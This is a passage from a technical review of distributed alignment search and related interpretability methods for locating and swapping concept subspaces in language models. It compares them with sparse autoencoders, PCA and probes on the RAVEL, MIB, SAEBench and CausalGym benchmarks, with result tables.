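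$$h_{\text{new}} = (I-W^\top W)\,h_{\text{base}} + W^\top W\,h_{\text{source}}$$

This is the subspace swap from the first section, with WᵀW as the projection. Multiplying a hidden vector by W gives its k coordinates in the subspace, and Wᵀ turns them back into a vector of the original size. The loss is the cross-entropy alone:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(M,F,x,x'),\,A_{E'}\big)$$

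Training starts from random directions. Each step performs an interchange intervention, then backpropagates the error through the layers above the swap to compute how each entry of W affected the probability of the label. Training updates only W and leaves the model's weights frozen. A standard parameterisation keeps the rows of W perpendicular after every update. Because the error passes through the later layers, DAS favours directions that affect the output, regardless of how much the activations vary along them. PCA and ordinary SAEs can't select directions this way.

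The loss depends on W only through WᵀW. If Q is any rotation of the k rows among themselves, then (QW)ᵀ(QW) = WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, so the swap is the same. DAS can therefore find a subspace but not particular axes within it. If a continent feature has 128 dimensions, there is no reason to expect the first one to mean anything on its own. For the same reason, it is enough to learn the k rows of W instead of a full rotation. A full rotation for Llama 2 7B has about 16.8 million entries, while W has about 524,000 when k is 128.

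Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether the first two are equal if and only if the last two are. The natural hypothesis is that the network works out both equalities and then compares them. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% with eight dimensions for each equality. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. When the researchers instead hypothesised that the layer stored the first object's identity, DAS reached about 51%, close to chance. These accuracies were measured on the training pairs, so DAS couldn't fit this wrong hypothesis even on the data it was trained on.

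A swap can succeed even if the feature doesn't represent the concept itself. In a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, Geiger and colleagues used DAS to find a feature that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". It scored 100%. They then learned a second rotation within the feature and could split off the identity of a single word with about 97% accuracy. The feature apparently contained the two words, and later layers could work out the relation from them. The same test on the small network's equality feature scored only 51%, so that feature did seem to represent the relation itself.

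### Choosing the number of dimensions

The experimenter has to choose k. Huang and colleagues tried 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions and selected the one with the best Disentangle score on development data. For most attributes, this was 512 or 2,048. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses a single dimension for true-or-false variables, which is a natural choice, although a model might well spread such a variable over more than one direction.

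Wu and colleagues tried to avoid this search with Boundless DAS, which learns the size of the subspace together with the rotation. It rotates the whole hidden vector with a matrix R and then applies a soft mask to the rotated coordinates. For a variable whose block of coordinates runs from boundary b₁ to boundary b₂, the mask at coordinate i is

$$M_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

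The mask is close to 1 between the boundaries and close to 0 elsewhere, and the temperature β controls how gradual the edges are. β falls from 50 to 0.1 during training, and for the final evaluation every mask entry is set to exactly 0 or 1. Boundless DAS is thus a kind of binary masking in which the space is learned along with the mask. The swapped coordinates must be next to each other, but this doesn't restrict which directions can be swapped, since the rotation can put any direction in any position.

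Wu and colleagues tested the method on the price game with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered 85% of the questions correctly. They compared four causal models, all of which solve the task perfectly. The two that check limits reached accuracies of 90% and 86% at their best locations. A model that computes the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and one that stores the range as a single variable reached 72%. Random rotations score about 50% for the first pair and 60% for the second, so the difference between the pairs is larger when measured against this baseline. Each successfully aligned variable needed only 5% to 10% of the space.

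The learned features also transferred to new prompts. When Wu and colleagues trained a rotation on a price range of $5.49 to $8.49 and tested it on $2.51 to $5.51, the best accuracy didn't fall. This is decent evidence that the feature represented the result of a comparison and wasn't tied to particular prices.

Boundless DAS hasn't ended the manual search for k. *Bucketing the Good Apples* sets k by hand, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) still lists the search over k as a requirement of standard DAS.

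The rotation can also be replaced with a non-linear map. Geiger and colleagues noted that the method is well defined for any invertible, differentiable map, though harder to implement efficiently. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) writes DAS in this general form, with k as a fixed "intervention size". According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), only one team entered the causal-variable track of a 2025 competition based on MIB, and it submitted two extensions of DAS, both with non-linear featurisers. More flexible maps can find features that a rotation would miss, but they also make it easier to fit a false hypothesis.

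### Sparing the other concepts

In its original form on RAVEL, DAS trains only on prompts about the attribute to be changed. To find a continent feature, for example, we put Tokyo's feature into "Paris is in the continent of" and train for the answer "Asia". Replacing Paris's whole hidden vector with Tokyo's would also produce "Asia". The loss is therefore low even for a subspace that carries the language and country as well as the continent, and training does nothing to remove them. A small k limits how much other information the subspace can carry, but the loss may favour directions that carry several attributes if they help to change the continent. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, swapping the continent feature found by DAS also changed the timezone 62% of the time, partly because most timezones in RAVEL begin with the name of a continent or something close to it, as in "Asia/Shanghai".

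Huang and colleagues' solution is to add a second kind of example. For each other attribute A*, they make the same swap on a prompt about A* and train the model's output to stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*) = \mathrm{CE}\big(\mathrm{II}(M,F_A,x^*,x'),\,A^*_E\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Disentangle}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{Cause}}+\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{A^*\neq A}\mathcal{L}_{\text{Iso}}(A^*)$$

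The result is multi-task DAS (MDAS). Putting Tokyo's continent feature into "People in Paris speak" should now still produce "French", and training penalises a subspace that also carries the language. Including a direction that carries both attributes lowers the Cause loss but raises the Iso loss, so training has to balance the two losses or find a better direction.

The same addition turns DBM into multi-task DBM (MDBM). MDBM usually doesn't need the L1 penalty, because the Iso loss already discourages swapping more coordinates than the task requires.

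The two parts of this loss have equal weight, as in the Disentangle score, so MDAS trains on a smooth version of the quantity that the benchmark measures. This gives it an advantage over methods whose training doesn't target Cause or Iso, though a high score isn't guaranteed because the test uses unseen entities or prompts.

The difference between DAS and MDAS is also less fundamental than it sounds. RAVEL's causal model labels prompts about the other attributes too, so if we include these prompts in the training data, the ordinary DAS loss penalises changes to those attributes. Sun and colleagues train HyperDAS this way, with a single cross-entropy term over both kinds of example.

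### Searching for the right token

Even when DAS learns the boundary, researchers still have to choose the layer and token position. Wu and colleagues tested seven layers and a series of token positions, with three random seeds each. One alignment took about an hour and a half on an A100 graphics processor, and all the experiments together took roughly two weeks on 16 of them. *PLOT* (2026) uses optimal transport, a technique for matching two sets of items with the smallest total mismatch, to match all the causal variables to possible locations jointly.

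HyperDAS keeps the layer fixed but trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to choose the tokens and the subspace. The hypernetwork takes a description of the concept in words, such as "the country of a city", and attends to the language model's hidden vectors for the base and source prompts. From these it computes a vector for the concept, which it uses to make both choices.

The hypernetwork first scores every pairing of a base token with a source token, as well as the option of leaving each base token unchanged. During training, it can use these scores to blend several source vectors. At test time, it pairs each base token with at most one source token and uses each source token at most once. An additional loss encourages such one-to-one pairings during training.

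It then adapts the subspace to the concept. HyperDAS has one learned 128-dimensional subspace for all concepts, and reflects it in a different direction for each. If v is the vector that the hypernetwork produces for a concept and R′ contains the shared directions, then

$$R = R'\left(I-\frac{2vv^\top}{v^\top v}\right)$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the new directions are still perpendicular and have length one, and learning another concept doesn't require a new matrix.

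With this design, the hypernetwork could get high Cause and Iso scores without separating the attributes. It would only need to check whether the base prompt is about the attribute to be changed, make a full swap if it is, and do nothing otherwise. Sun and colleagues prevent this by hiding the part of the base prompt that reveals the attribute.

They compared HyperDAS with MDAS on Llama 3 8B. MDAS always intervened on the last token of the entity's name. Each cell gives the Cause / Iso scores as percentages, and the last row gives the average Disentangle score.

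| Entity type | MDAS | HyperDAS | HyperDAS, same token rule for base and source |
|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 / 77.9 | 70.8 / 93.9 | 76.9 / 90.9 |
| Nobel laureate | 56.0 / 93.5 | 55.4 / 95.1 | 59.2 / 88.4 |
| Occupation | 50.7 / 88.1 | 50.4 / 99.1 | 47.1 / 89.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 / 97.9 | 92.7 / 97.2 | 94.8 / 97.5 |
| Verb | 74.3 / 79.6 | 93.0 / 98.9 | 42.3 / 82.9 |
| Average Disentangle | 76.0 | 84.7 | 76.9 |

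These HyperDAS results come from a separate hypernetwork for each entity type. A single hypernetwork for all five types scored 80.7 according to the paper, though its individual scores average 81.7. Most of the improvement over MDAS comes from cities and verbs, and there is hardly any for Nobel laureates.

The last column shows a version that treats base and source alike when it chooses tokens. Sun and colleagues trained it because they reasoned that if a concept has a location, one should be able to read it and change it in the same place. Its average is barely better than that of MDAS, mainly because it fails on verbs. Trained on all entity types at once, it fell to 54.8, with Cause scores between 2% and 22%. The better, asymmetric version usually takes the attribute from the last token of the source's name, but for names with three tokens it tends to insert the attribute at the second-to-last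 token of the base's name. Its higher score is therefore good evidence that it controls the output better, but weaker evidence that it has found where the model stores the concept.

### A probe trained on labels

It is useful to compare these methods with one that learns a subspace from attribute labels alone. Huang and colleagues include such a method in RAVEL, the relaxed linear adversarial probe (RLAP), which they adapt from earlier work on erasing concepts from hidden vectors. It solves

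$$\min_{\theta}\max_{W}\sum_{x}\mathrm{CE}\big(\theta^\top(I-W^\top W)\,h(x),\,A_{E_x}\big)$$

W again has k perpendicular rows, but here it removes a subspace from the hidden vector instead of swapping it. A linear probe θ is trained to predict the attribute from what is left, while W is trained to make the probe fail. If W succeeds, the removed subspace contains whatever a linear probe could have used to predict the attribute, and this subspace becomes the feature. The test on RAVEL then swaps the subspace exactly as for DAS. Since the two methods produce the same kind of feature, comparing them mostly compares their training signals.

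RLAP's subspace can be too large because attributes are correlated. If a hidden vector encodes that people in a city speak Japanese, a probe can use that to predict that the city is in Asia. To make the probe fail, W has to remove the directions for both language and continent, and swapping the subspace may then change both attributes. The subspace can also be too small, because the model's later layers aren't limited to linear operations and may use information that a linear probe can't detect. RLAP never runs these layers, so it can't correct either mistake.

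As with SAE latents, the directions that detect a concept may not be the ones that control it, and Muratore and Mathis cite work from 2026 that found the two almost perpendicular. The methods also found features of different sizes in RAVEL, even though Huang and colleagues used the same development score to choose the number of dimensions for all three. For attributes that a linear probe predicts well, RLAP usually did best with 32 or 128 dimensions, while DAS and MDAS did best with 512 or 2,048 for most attributes.

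### Training costs

Counterfactual training is expensive per example because every step goes through the language model. Huang and colleagues report times on a single RTX A6000 graphics processor:

| Method | Reported training time |
|---|---|
| SAE, 16,384 latents | 100 seconds per 100,000 examples |
| DBM-based methods | 35 seconds per 1,000 examples |
| DAS and MDAS, k = 128 | 50 seconds per 1,000 examples |
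| RLAP, k = 128 | 1 hour per 100 iterations |

By these figures, DAS takes about 50 times as long per example as an SAE. The SAE's time excludes running the language model to record the hidden vectors, but this happens only once, and the SAE then trains without the model.

Whether DAS or an SAE takes less compute overall depends on how many concepts we want. One SAE covers every concept at its location, while DAS has to be trained again for each one. A complete DAS search over RAVEL's 23 attributes, the 32 layers of Llama 2 7B and four values of k would take 2,944 training runs. But for a single feature at a known location, DAS may need only a few minutes per pass through the data, far less than training a general-purpose SAE on billions of tokens.

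HyperDAS shares its training across concepts but needs a large network to do so. Sun and colleagues estimate that for the country attribute, one pass through the data takes 2.4 times as much computation with HyperDAS as with MDAS. Training all 23 attributes together takes less memory with HyperDAS, 68 GB compared with about 110 GB for MDAS.

### Levels of supervision

The table below arranges the methods by the information they use, with a city's continent as the example. For PCA and SAEs, it follows RAVEL, which selects their coordinates with a probe. MIB selects them with DBM instead.

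| Information used in training | Example | Methods that learn directions | Methods that select coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden vectors only | The vectors for many sentences about cities | PCA, SAE | None |
| Attribute labels | The vector for Tokyo, with the label "Asia" | RLAP | L1 probe on PCA components or SAE latents |
| Desired outputs | "Paris is in the continent of", with Tokyo's feature, should give "Asia" | DAS, Boundless DAS | DBM |
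| Desired outputs, and outputs that must not change | In addition, "People in Paris speak", with Tokyo's feature, should still give "French" | MDAS, HyperDAS | MDBM |

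## What the benchmarks found

Methods trained on counterfactuals beat PCA and SAEs in almost every comparison on RAVEL and MIB. The size of their advantage is harder to judge, because a method can get a fairly high score without separating any concepts.

### RAVEL on Llama 2 7B

Huang and colleagues compared seven methods on Llama 2 7B, and a baseline that swaps the whole hidden vector regardless of which attribute is meant to change. The table shows their Disentangle scores, averaged over the five entity types. The "no intervention" row is a calculation explained below, not one of their results.

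| Method | Unseen entities | Unseen prompts | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | Counterfactuals |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 | Counterfactuals |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 53.9 | Counterfactuals |
| DBM | 52.2 | 49.8 | Counterfactuals |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 50.9 | Attribute labels |
| SAE | 48.6 | 46.8 | None |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 | None |
| Whole vector | 40.5 | 39.5 | None |
| No intervention (calculated) | about 48 | about 48 | None |

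Scores rose roughly with the amount of supervision. RLAP and DAS differ mainly in their training signal, and DAS scored 7.7 points higher on unseen entities and 6.4 higher on unseen prompts. Adding a loss that penalises disturbing other attributes raised DAS's scores by another 3.6 and 8.3 points, respectively, and DBM's by 1.5 and 4.1.

These test results come from single runs, so we don't know how much they would change with a different random start. A difference of a point or two, such as the one between the SAE and RLAP on unseen entities, probably means little.

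### The score for doing nothing

A feature with no coordinates scores near 50%, and the exact baseline depends on the model's accuracy. Llama 2 7B answers 97.1% of the city prompts correctly, so Iso would be about 97.1. Cause would be close to 0, except for pairs of cities that share the attribute, so the Disentangle score would be about 48.6. The model's average accuracy over all five entity types is 95.4%, which gives a baseline of 47.7.

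Coincidental matches could raise this baseline, but probably not by much. For the size of physical objects, which has only four possible values, the best feature that DBM found had an Iso score of 98.0 and a Cause score of 2.0. This feature had almost no effect and rarely produced a match by coincidence.

By this standard, the SAE achieved very little, scoring about one point above the baseline on unseen entities and one point below it on unseen prompts. PCA scored eight or nine points below the baseline, so its swaps disrupted other attributes more than they changed the intended one. Its scores were within about a point of those for swapping the whole vector. On verbs, PCA came close to swapping the whole vector, with a Cause score of 78.6 and an Iso score of 4.0.

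MDAS scored about 12 points higher than leaving the model unchanged on unseen entities, and 18 points higher on unseen prompts. The SAE was on average no better than leaving the model unchanged, although its raw score of 48.6, compared with 60.1 for MDAS, could suggest that it was only somewhat weaker.

The separate scores for cities show how the methods differ. Each cell gives Cause / Iso for unseen cities.

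| Attribute | PCA | SAE | DAS | MDAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 45.2 / 32.7 | 15.2 / 82.5 | 86.4 / 67.3 | 69.2 / 92.1 |
| Country | 58.6 / 36.3 | 70.0 / 40.4 | 83.8 / 30.1 | 65.6 / 82.7 |
| Language | 33.3 / 34.2 | 5.0 / 91.8 | 74.0 / 36.3 | 51.7 / 86.4 |
| Latitude | 44.2 / 32.7 | 17.4 / 92.1 | 63.2 / 52.7 | 47.6 / 91.4 |
| Longitude | 35.4 / 39.3 | 21.2 / 93.3 | 56.6 / 50.3 | 46.0 / 93.1 |
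| Timezone | 36.6 / 36.0 | 13.6 / 91.1 | 74.0 / 71.0 | 62.4 / 92.9 |
| Average | 42.2 / 35.2 | 23.7 / 81.9 | 73.0 / 51.3 | 57.1 / 89.8 |

Compared with no intervention, MDAS raised the Cause score by 57 points and lowered the Iso score by 7. DAS raised Cause by 73 points but lowered Iso by 46. The SAE raised Cause by 24 points and lowered Iso by 15, while PCA raised Cause by 42 and lowered Iso by 62.

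The SAE's average combines two kinds of result. For five of the six attributes, its best feature changed little of anything. The country feature changed the country 70% of the time but left the other attributes intact only 40% of the time, so it probably encoded much of the city's identity. The SAE did not both change the target attribute and preserve the others in either case, though its longitude feature had a Disentangle score of 57.3, which is clearly better than doing nothing.

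MDAS also failed on some attributes. On unseen verbs, its feature for the past tense had a Cause score of 1.2 and an Iso score of 88.4, so it too had almost no effect. DAS had the opposite problem, with scores of 92.0 and 11.9, and in effect swapped the whole verb. No method had an overall score above 52 on unseen verbs. For Nobel laureates, the MDAS features for award year and birth year had Cause scores of 4.0 and 2.0. These attributes have many possible values (every verb has its own past tense), so a feature has to work for values that were not in its training data.

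On unseen entities, MDAS outscores the SAE by anywhere from 1.4 points for verbs to 20.6 for cities. MDAS's low score on verbs may be specific to this model or setup, since it averaged about 77 on verbs in Sun and colleagues' later experiments with Llama 3 8B.

The lead is also larger on unseen prompts (18.8 points) than on unseen entities (11.5 points). For example, the Cause score of the award-year feature rises from 4.0 on unseen entities to 27.4 on familiar ones. Some of the extra lead may therefore come from learning about particular entities. If so, the results on unseen entities are the better guide to whether MDAS has found a general feature.

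### Attributes that no method separates

Huang and colleagues also measured how often changing one attribute of a city changed each of the others. Country and language stood out, as did latitude and longitude. When DAS learned a feature for one attribute in either pair, swapping that feature also changed the other attribute. MDAS, which is trained to prevent this, still couldn't fully separate either pair, though language and continent could be separated.

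All five supervised methods (RLAP, DBM, MDBM, DAS and MDAS) had difficulty separating the same pairs of attributes. These methods have different objectives, so their agreement is decent evidence that Llama 2 7B itself stores the paired attributes together, at least at the tokens and layers tested. It is weaker evidence against a nonlinear separation, because all five methods swap linear subspaces or sets of neurons.

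Country and language go together, as expected, because one usually predicts the other. The link between latitude and longitude is more surprising, because Huang and colleagues chose them as attributes with little correlation. Both are given in degrees, and the model might represent a city's position as a whole, but we can't tell from the scores whether either of these is the reason.

How well attributes separate also depends on the layer. The MDAS feature for country had a fairly high Cause score from layer 8 onwards, but its Iso score was only about 0.5 at layer 8 and rose to 0.8 by layer 16, where the Disentangle score peaked. In earlier layers, the features didn't generalise to unseen cities.

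### Four public SAEs on GPT-2 small

RAVEL selected SAE latents with a probe, so the SAE might have contained good features that the probe missed. Chaudhary and Geiger instead selected features the same way in every feature space, including the neurons, by training a mask on counterfactuals. DAS learned its rotation and mask together.

The goal of the experiment with GPT-2 small was to change a city's country without changing its continent, and the reverse. GPT-2 small has much less factual knowledge than Llama 2 7B, so each prompt included five solved examples. The dataset included only cities with single-token names whose country and continent the model gave correctly. This left 40 cities, which gave 1,600 base and source pairs for each of the two targets. The training set contained 70% of the pairs and the test set 20%.

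The SAEs were a top-k SAE from OpenAI, a standard SAE from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and the two end-to-end SAEs from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The table gives the Disentangle score, which here is the average of the country and continent accuracies.

| Feature space | Layer 1, change country | Layer 1, change continent | Layer 5, change country | Layer 5, change continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
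| DAS | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| OpenAI SAE | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Bloom SAE | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 39 |
| Apollo SAE, end-to-end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 40 |

Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that the best SAE only matches the neurons and that no SAE comes near DAS. The individual accuracies behind the averages suggest a worse result for both the SAE and the neurons.

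At layer 1, the mask for changing the country swapped 89% of the neurons. It changed the country correctly 96% of the time, but left the continent unchanged only 46% of the time. The mask for changing the continent swapped 12% of the neurons. It left the country unchanged 97% of the time and gave the continent the intended value 48% of the time.

We would expect almost these numbers if the first mask swapped the whole city, the second swapped nothing, and nearly half of the pairs were on the same continent. Paris and Rome, for example, are both in Europe, so the test counts the continent as correct whatever the intervention does. On this reading, a featuriser can score about 72 without separating country from continent. The OpenAI SAE has nearly the same pattern, with a country accuracy of 95% and a continent accuracy of 51% when the target is the country. It matches the neurons because the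 mask could not separate the two attributes in either feature space.

The other three SAEs scored lower, probably in part because of reconstruction error. When Chaudhary and Geiger replaced the hidden vector at layer 1 with the OpenAI SAE's reconstruction and swapped nothing, GPT-2 small kept 95% of its knowledge about the cities. With the Bloom SAE, it kept 56% on the country-test prompts and 47% on the continent-test prompts. The figures for the second Apollo SAE are hard to reconcile, because the model kept only 1% of its knowledge after reconstruction but gave the intended country 86% of the time after a swap.

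DAS kept the continent 93% of the time while changing the country 94% of the time, so it separated the two. Suitable linear subspaces therefore exist, and an SAE whose latents spanned them could have scored just as well. DAS's scores stayed near 95 through the first seven layers and then fell, because the model moves information about the city to other tokens.

But a score of 94 isn't typical of DAS. The training and test pairs came from the same 40 cities, and the method had to leave only one other attribute unchanged. On RAVEL's unseen cities, the MDAS country feature had to leave five other attributes unchanged, and its Disentangle score was about 74.

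### MIB: more tasks and models

MIB tests whether the pattern holds beyond facts about cities. Mueller and colleagues ran five tasks on up to four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small. They compared DAS with masks on neurons, principal components and SAE latents, and with swapping the whole vector.

The first task uses part of RAVEL and covers three attributes of cities. The next two are multiple-choice tasks with four options each. In the simpler one, the model is told an object's colour and then asked for it. The other, ARC (Easy), consists of school science questions. In both, the researchers look for two variables, the position of the correct option and its letter. The fourth task is two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry.

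For these four tasks, the search covered a few hand-picked tokens at every layer of the model. In RAVEL, for example, these included the last token of the city's name and the last token of the prompt. Each cell below gives the interchange intervention accuracy averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| Task and variable | Model | DAS | Neurons + mask | PCA + mask | SAE + mask | Whole vector |
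|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | Gemma 2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 63 (70) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Gemma 2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 47 (53) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| RAVEL, language | Gemma 2 | 62 (70) | 54 (58) | 50 (56) | 53 (59) | 45 (56) |
| RAVEL, continent | Llama 3.1 | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 62 (74) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| RAVEL, country | Llama 3.1 | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 48 (54) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
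| RAVEL, language | Llama 3.1 | 63 (70) | 58 (64) | 53 (57) | 55 (57) | 47 (57) |
| Colour questions, letter | Gemma 2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 57 (96) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Colour questions, position | Gemma 2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 52 (81) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
| Colour questions, letter | Llama 3.1 | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 65 (99) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Colour questions, position | Llama 3.1 | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 53 (74) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
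| Colour questions, letter | Qwen 2.5 | 86 (95) | 46 (94) | 22 (76) | – | 35 (99) |
| Colour questions, position | Qwen 2.5 | 78 (100) | 60 (99) | 54 (100) | – | 49 (99) |
| Science questions, letter | Gemma 2 | 88 (94) | 82 (99) | 78 (98) | 70 (89) | 63 (100) |
| Science questions, position | Gemma 2 | 76 (88) | 63 (80) | 64 (81) | 54 (70) | 43 (74) |
| Science questions, letter | Llama 3.1 | 88 (99) | 85 (100) | 84 (100) | 74 (94) | 68 (100) |
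| Science questions, position | Llama 3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 72 (83) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Addition, carry | Gemma 2 | 31 (35) | 33 (43) | 32 (44) | 32 (44) | 29 (35) |
| Addition, carry | Llama 3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 37 (56) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

Averaged over layers, DAS has the highest accuracy in 17 of the 18 rows. SAE latents don't beat neurons in any of the 16 rows where Mueller and colleagues tested them. Principal components beat neurons in only two rows, both for the position of the answer in science questions, by at most three points.

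This is stronger evidence about SAEs than the original RAVEL results. The SAEs came from public suites trained on far more text, the intervention added the reconstruction error back, and the latents were chosen using counterfactuals. Even so, swapping their latents worked less well than swapping neurons.

Mueller and colleagues describe SAE features as the worst option apart from swapping the whole vector. Their results support this for science questions, where SAE features score 8 to 17 points lower than principal components. But SAE features score slightly higher than principal components in all six RAVEL rows, and much higher for the letter in colour questions. The colour task has only about 100 training examples, which Mueller and colleagues suspect is too few to compute good principal components. Its test sets have only 50 questions each, so a difference of a few points at the best layer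 could be chance.

MIB's RAVEL scores should be compared with the score of a method that changes nothing. Half of the base prompts ask about the attribute the experimenter is trying to change, and half ask about another. A method that changes nothing gets the second half right, so it scores about 50, or a little more if some base and source cities share the attribute. For country, PCA and SAE features average between 47 and 50, so they show no separation between attributes. DAS averages 57 or 58, which is only a little better. Continent is easier, and even the SAE features score above the baseline, at 64.

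The fifth task, indirect object identification, uses unfinished sentences about two people, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the right answer is "Mary". Mueller and colleagues studied four of GPT-2 small's attention heads, which are components that move information between tokens. Earlier work had found that these heads make the model less likely to repeat the subject, "John". The heads carry two signals, the subject's position and its name, and the task is to change one without changing the other.

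The causal model here predicts the gap between the language model's scores for the two names, so MIB reports the mean squared error of the prediction (lower is better).

| Method | Subject's position | Subject's name |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 2.20 | 2.08 |
| Neurons + mask | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| PCA + mask | 2.24 | 2.33 |
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |

DAS has the lowest error again, but its advantage for position is tiny. Even swapping whole heads separates the two signals to some extent, since the best arrangement assigns three heads to position and the fourth to the name. MIB has no SAE result for this task.

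### Where DAS does not lead

DAS trails on the layer average only for the carry variable in Gemma 2. Half of the addition problems have a random source, and in half of those the carry should stay the same. The other half have a source that always changes the carry, so a method that does nothing is right 25% of the time. The methods average 29% to 33% on Gemma 2, which Mueller and colleagues describe as chance, so their ranking isn't very meaningful. At the best layer, the three masking methods reach 43% or 44% and DAS reaches 35%, but all of them fail on most pairs.

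Llama 3.1 gives better results than Gemma 2, with DAS at 54% on average and 65% at its best layer. Mueller and colleagues think this is probably because Llama 3.1 treats a two-digit number as a single token, whereas Gemma 2 splits it into digits. They also suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or that finding it might require a non-linear feature space.

The other exception is the letter of the correct answer. On science questions with Gemma 2, DAS reaches 94% at its best layer, while masked neurons reach 99% and swapping the whole vector reaches 100%. Swapping the whole vector also reaches 99% or 100% for the letter in every other row.

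A method can sometimes get the letter right without separating it from anything else. Once the model has worked out its answer, the hidden vector at the last token may hold the letter and little else that affects the output, in which case copying the whole vector copies the answer. DAS can only copy a subspace, so it can do worse if training doesn't find quite the right one. Copying the whole vector fails in layers where the position and the letter both matter, which is why it averages only 63% for science questions on Gemma 2.

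The averages over layers are therefore better evidence of separation than the best layers, at least for the letter. Results for the position are more informative, even at the best layer. In colour questions, DAS reaches 93% on Gemma 2 and 91% on Llama 3.1, compared with 84% and 73% for masked neurons. But on Qwen 2.5, every method reaches 99% or 100% at its best layer, so the task doesn't distinguish between them.

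Mueller and colleagues didn't search exhaustively for the best settings of any method, so their scores are baselines that others can improve on, and the gap between DAS and the other methods could change.

### SAEBench's version of RAVEL

SAEBench compares SAEs with each other and doesn't include DAS in its main comparison. Its version of RAVEL trains a mask to choose which latents to swap, as MIB does, but doesn't restore the reconstruction error. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose with the number of active latents. In the largest dictionaries, Matryoshka SAEs led when 40 to 200 latents were active.

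*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports scores for SAEs trained on whitened hidden vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Whitening rescales the vectors so that they vary equally in every direction. In one configuration, the overall score averaged 0.717 over five random seeds, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an isolation score of 0.736. The overall score had a standard deviation of 0.009 between seeds, so a difference of 0.01 between two SAE variants could easily be noise.

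A score of 0.717 is higher than MDAS's score in the original RAVEL, but the two aren't comparable because they come from different language models and different versions of the test. Even on the same model, Gemma 2 2B, MIB's SAE features averaged only 49% to 64% on RAVEL attributes. Comparisons between methods are useful only within one benchmark, and SAEBench's test doesn't measure how far SAEs are behind DAS.

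*C²R* (2026) used the same test to evaluate a new SAE training penalty meant to reduce feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several latents, and feature absorption. With absorption, a latent for "India" might fire in place of a latent for "Asia" on Indian cities. The penalty reduced both problems compared with an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, but the RAVEL score stayed about the same. This is some evidence that absorption isn't the main obstacle to separating countries from continents, where one might expect it to be especially harmful. However, Matryoshka SAEs have even less absorption and score higher on RAVEL.

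Karvonen and colleagues point out that changing a few important latents can be enough to change the model's answer in RAVEL, even if the concept is spread over many more. An SAE can therefore do well on RAVEL without gathering all of a concept into a small group of latents, so they designed two new tests that set latents to zero instead. Setting latents to zero removes a concept only if the experimenter has found all the latents that carry it.

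### CausalGym

*CausalGym* (2024), a benchmark by Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, measures how well interpretability methods can change a model's behaviour on a range of linguistic rather than factual tasks. The paper uses two of these tasks to study how the effects develop during training. One concerns words such as "any" and "ever", which normally need a negation or something similar earlier in the sentence. The other concerns sentences such as "I know what the boy ate", where "what" is the object of a verb that comes later.

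DAS performs impressively on the benchmark, but the benchmark also introduces control tasks to make the comparison fairer. In a control task, a method must learn an arbitrary relationship that there is no reason to expect in the model. If DAS can do this too, its flexibility may explain some of its success on the real task. RAVEL and MIB guard against this mainly by testing on new examples.

Most of the evidence for DAS comes from people who helped to invent it. Geiger and Potts both co-wrote the DAS paper and RAVEL. Geiger also co-wrote the GPT-2 study and MIB, and Potts co-wrote CausalGym. This overlap doesn't make the results wrong. Much of the code and data is public, and MIB has authors from a dozen institutions and a leaderboard that anyone can enter. But researchers tend to know best how to tune their own methods, so independent entries are especially valuable.

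### Entries since MIB

Two entries in the 2025 competition based on MIB were non-linear extensions of DAS. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the "non-linear" version adds a small neural network only during training. The "orthogonal" version leaves out the network and keeps only a tanh function, which squeezes every value to between −1 and 1.

The results below are for Llama 3.1, again with the best layer in brackets.

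| Variable | DAS | Orthogonal | Non-linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| RAVEL, country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| RAVEL, language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Colour questions, letter | 94 (100) | – | 95 (100) |
| Colour questions, position | 77 (91) | – | 81 (94) |
| Addition, carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | – |

The improvement on RAVEL is as large as the original gap between DAS and SAE features. Both new methods gain 12 points on average for country, the variable on which DAS had been weakest. The gains elsewhere are small, and the orthogonal method doesn't improve on DAS for the carry. This is weak evidence, from only one attempt, against the idea that a non-linear feature space would solve that problem.

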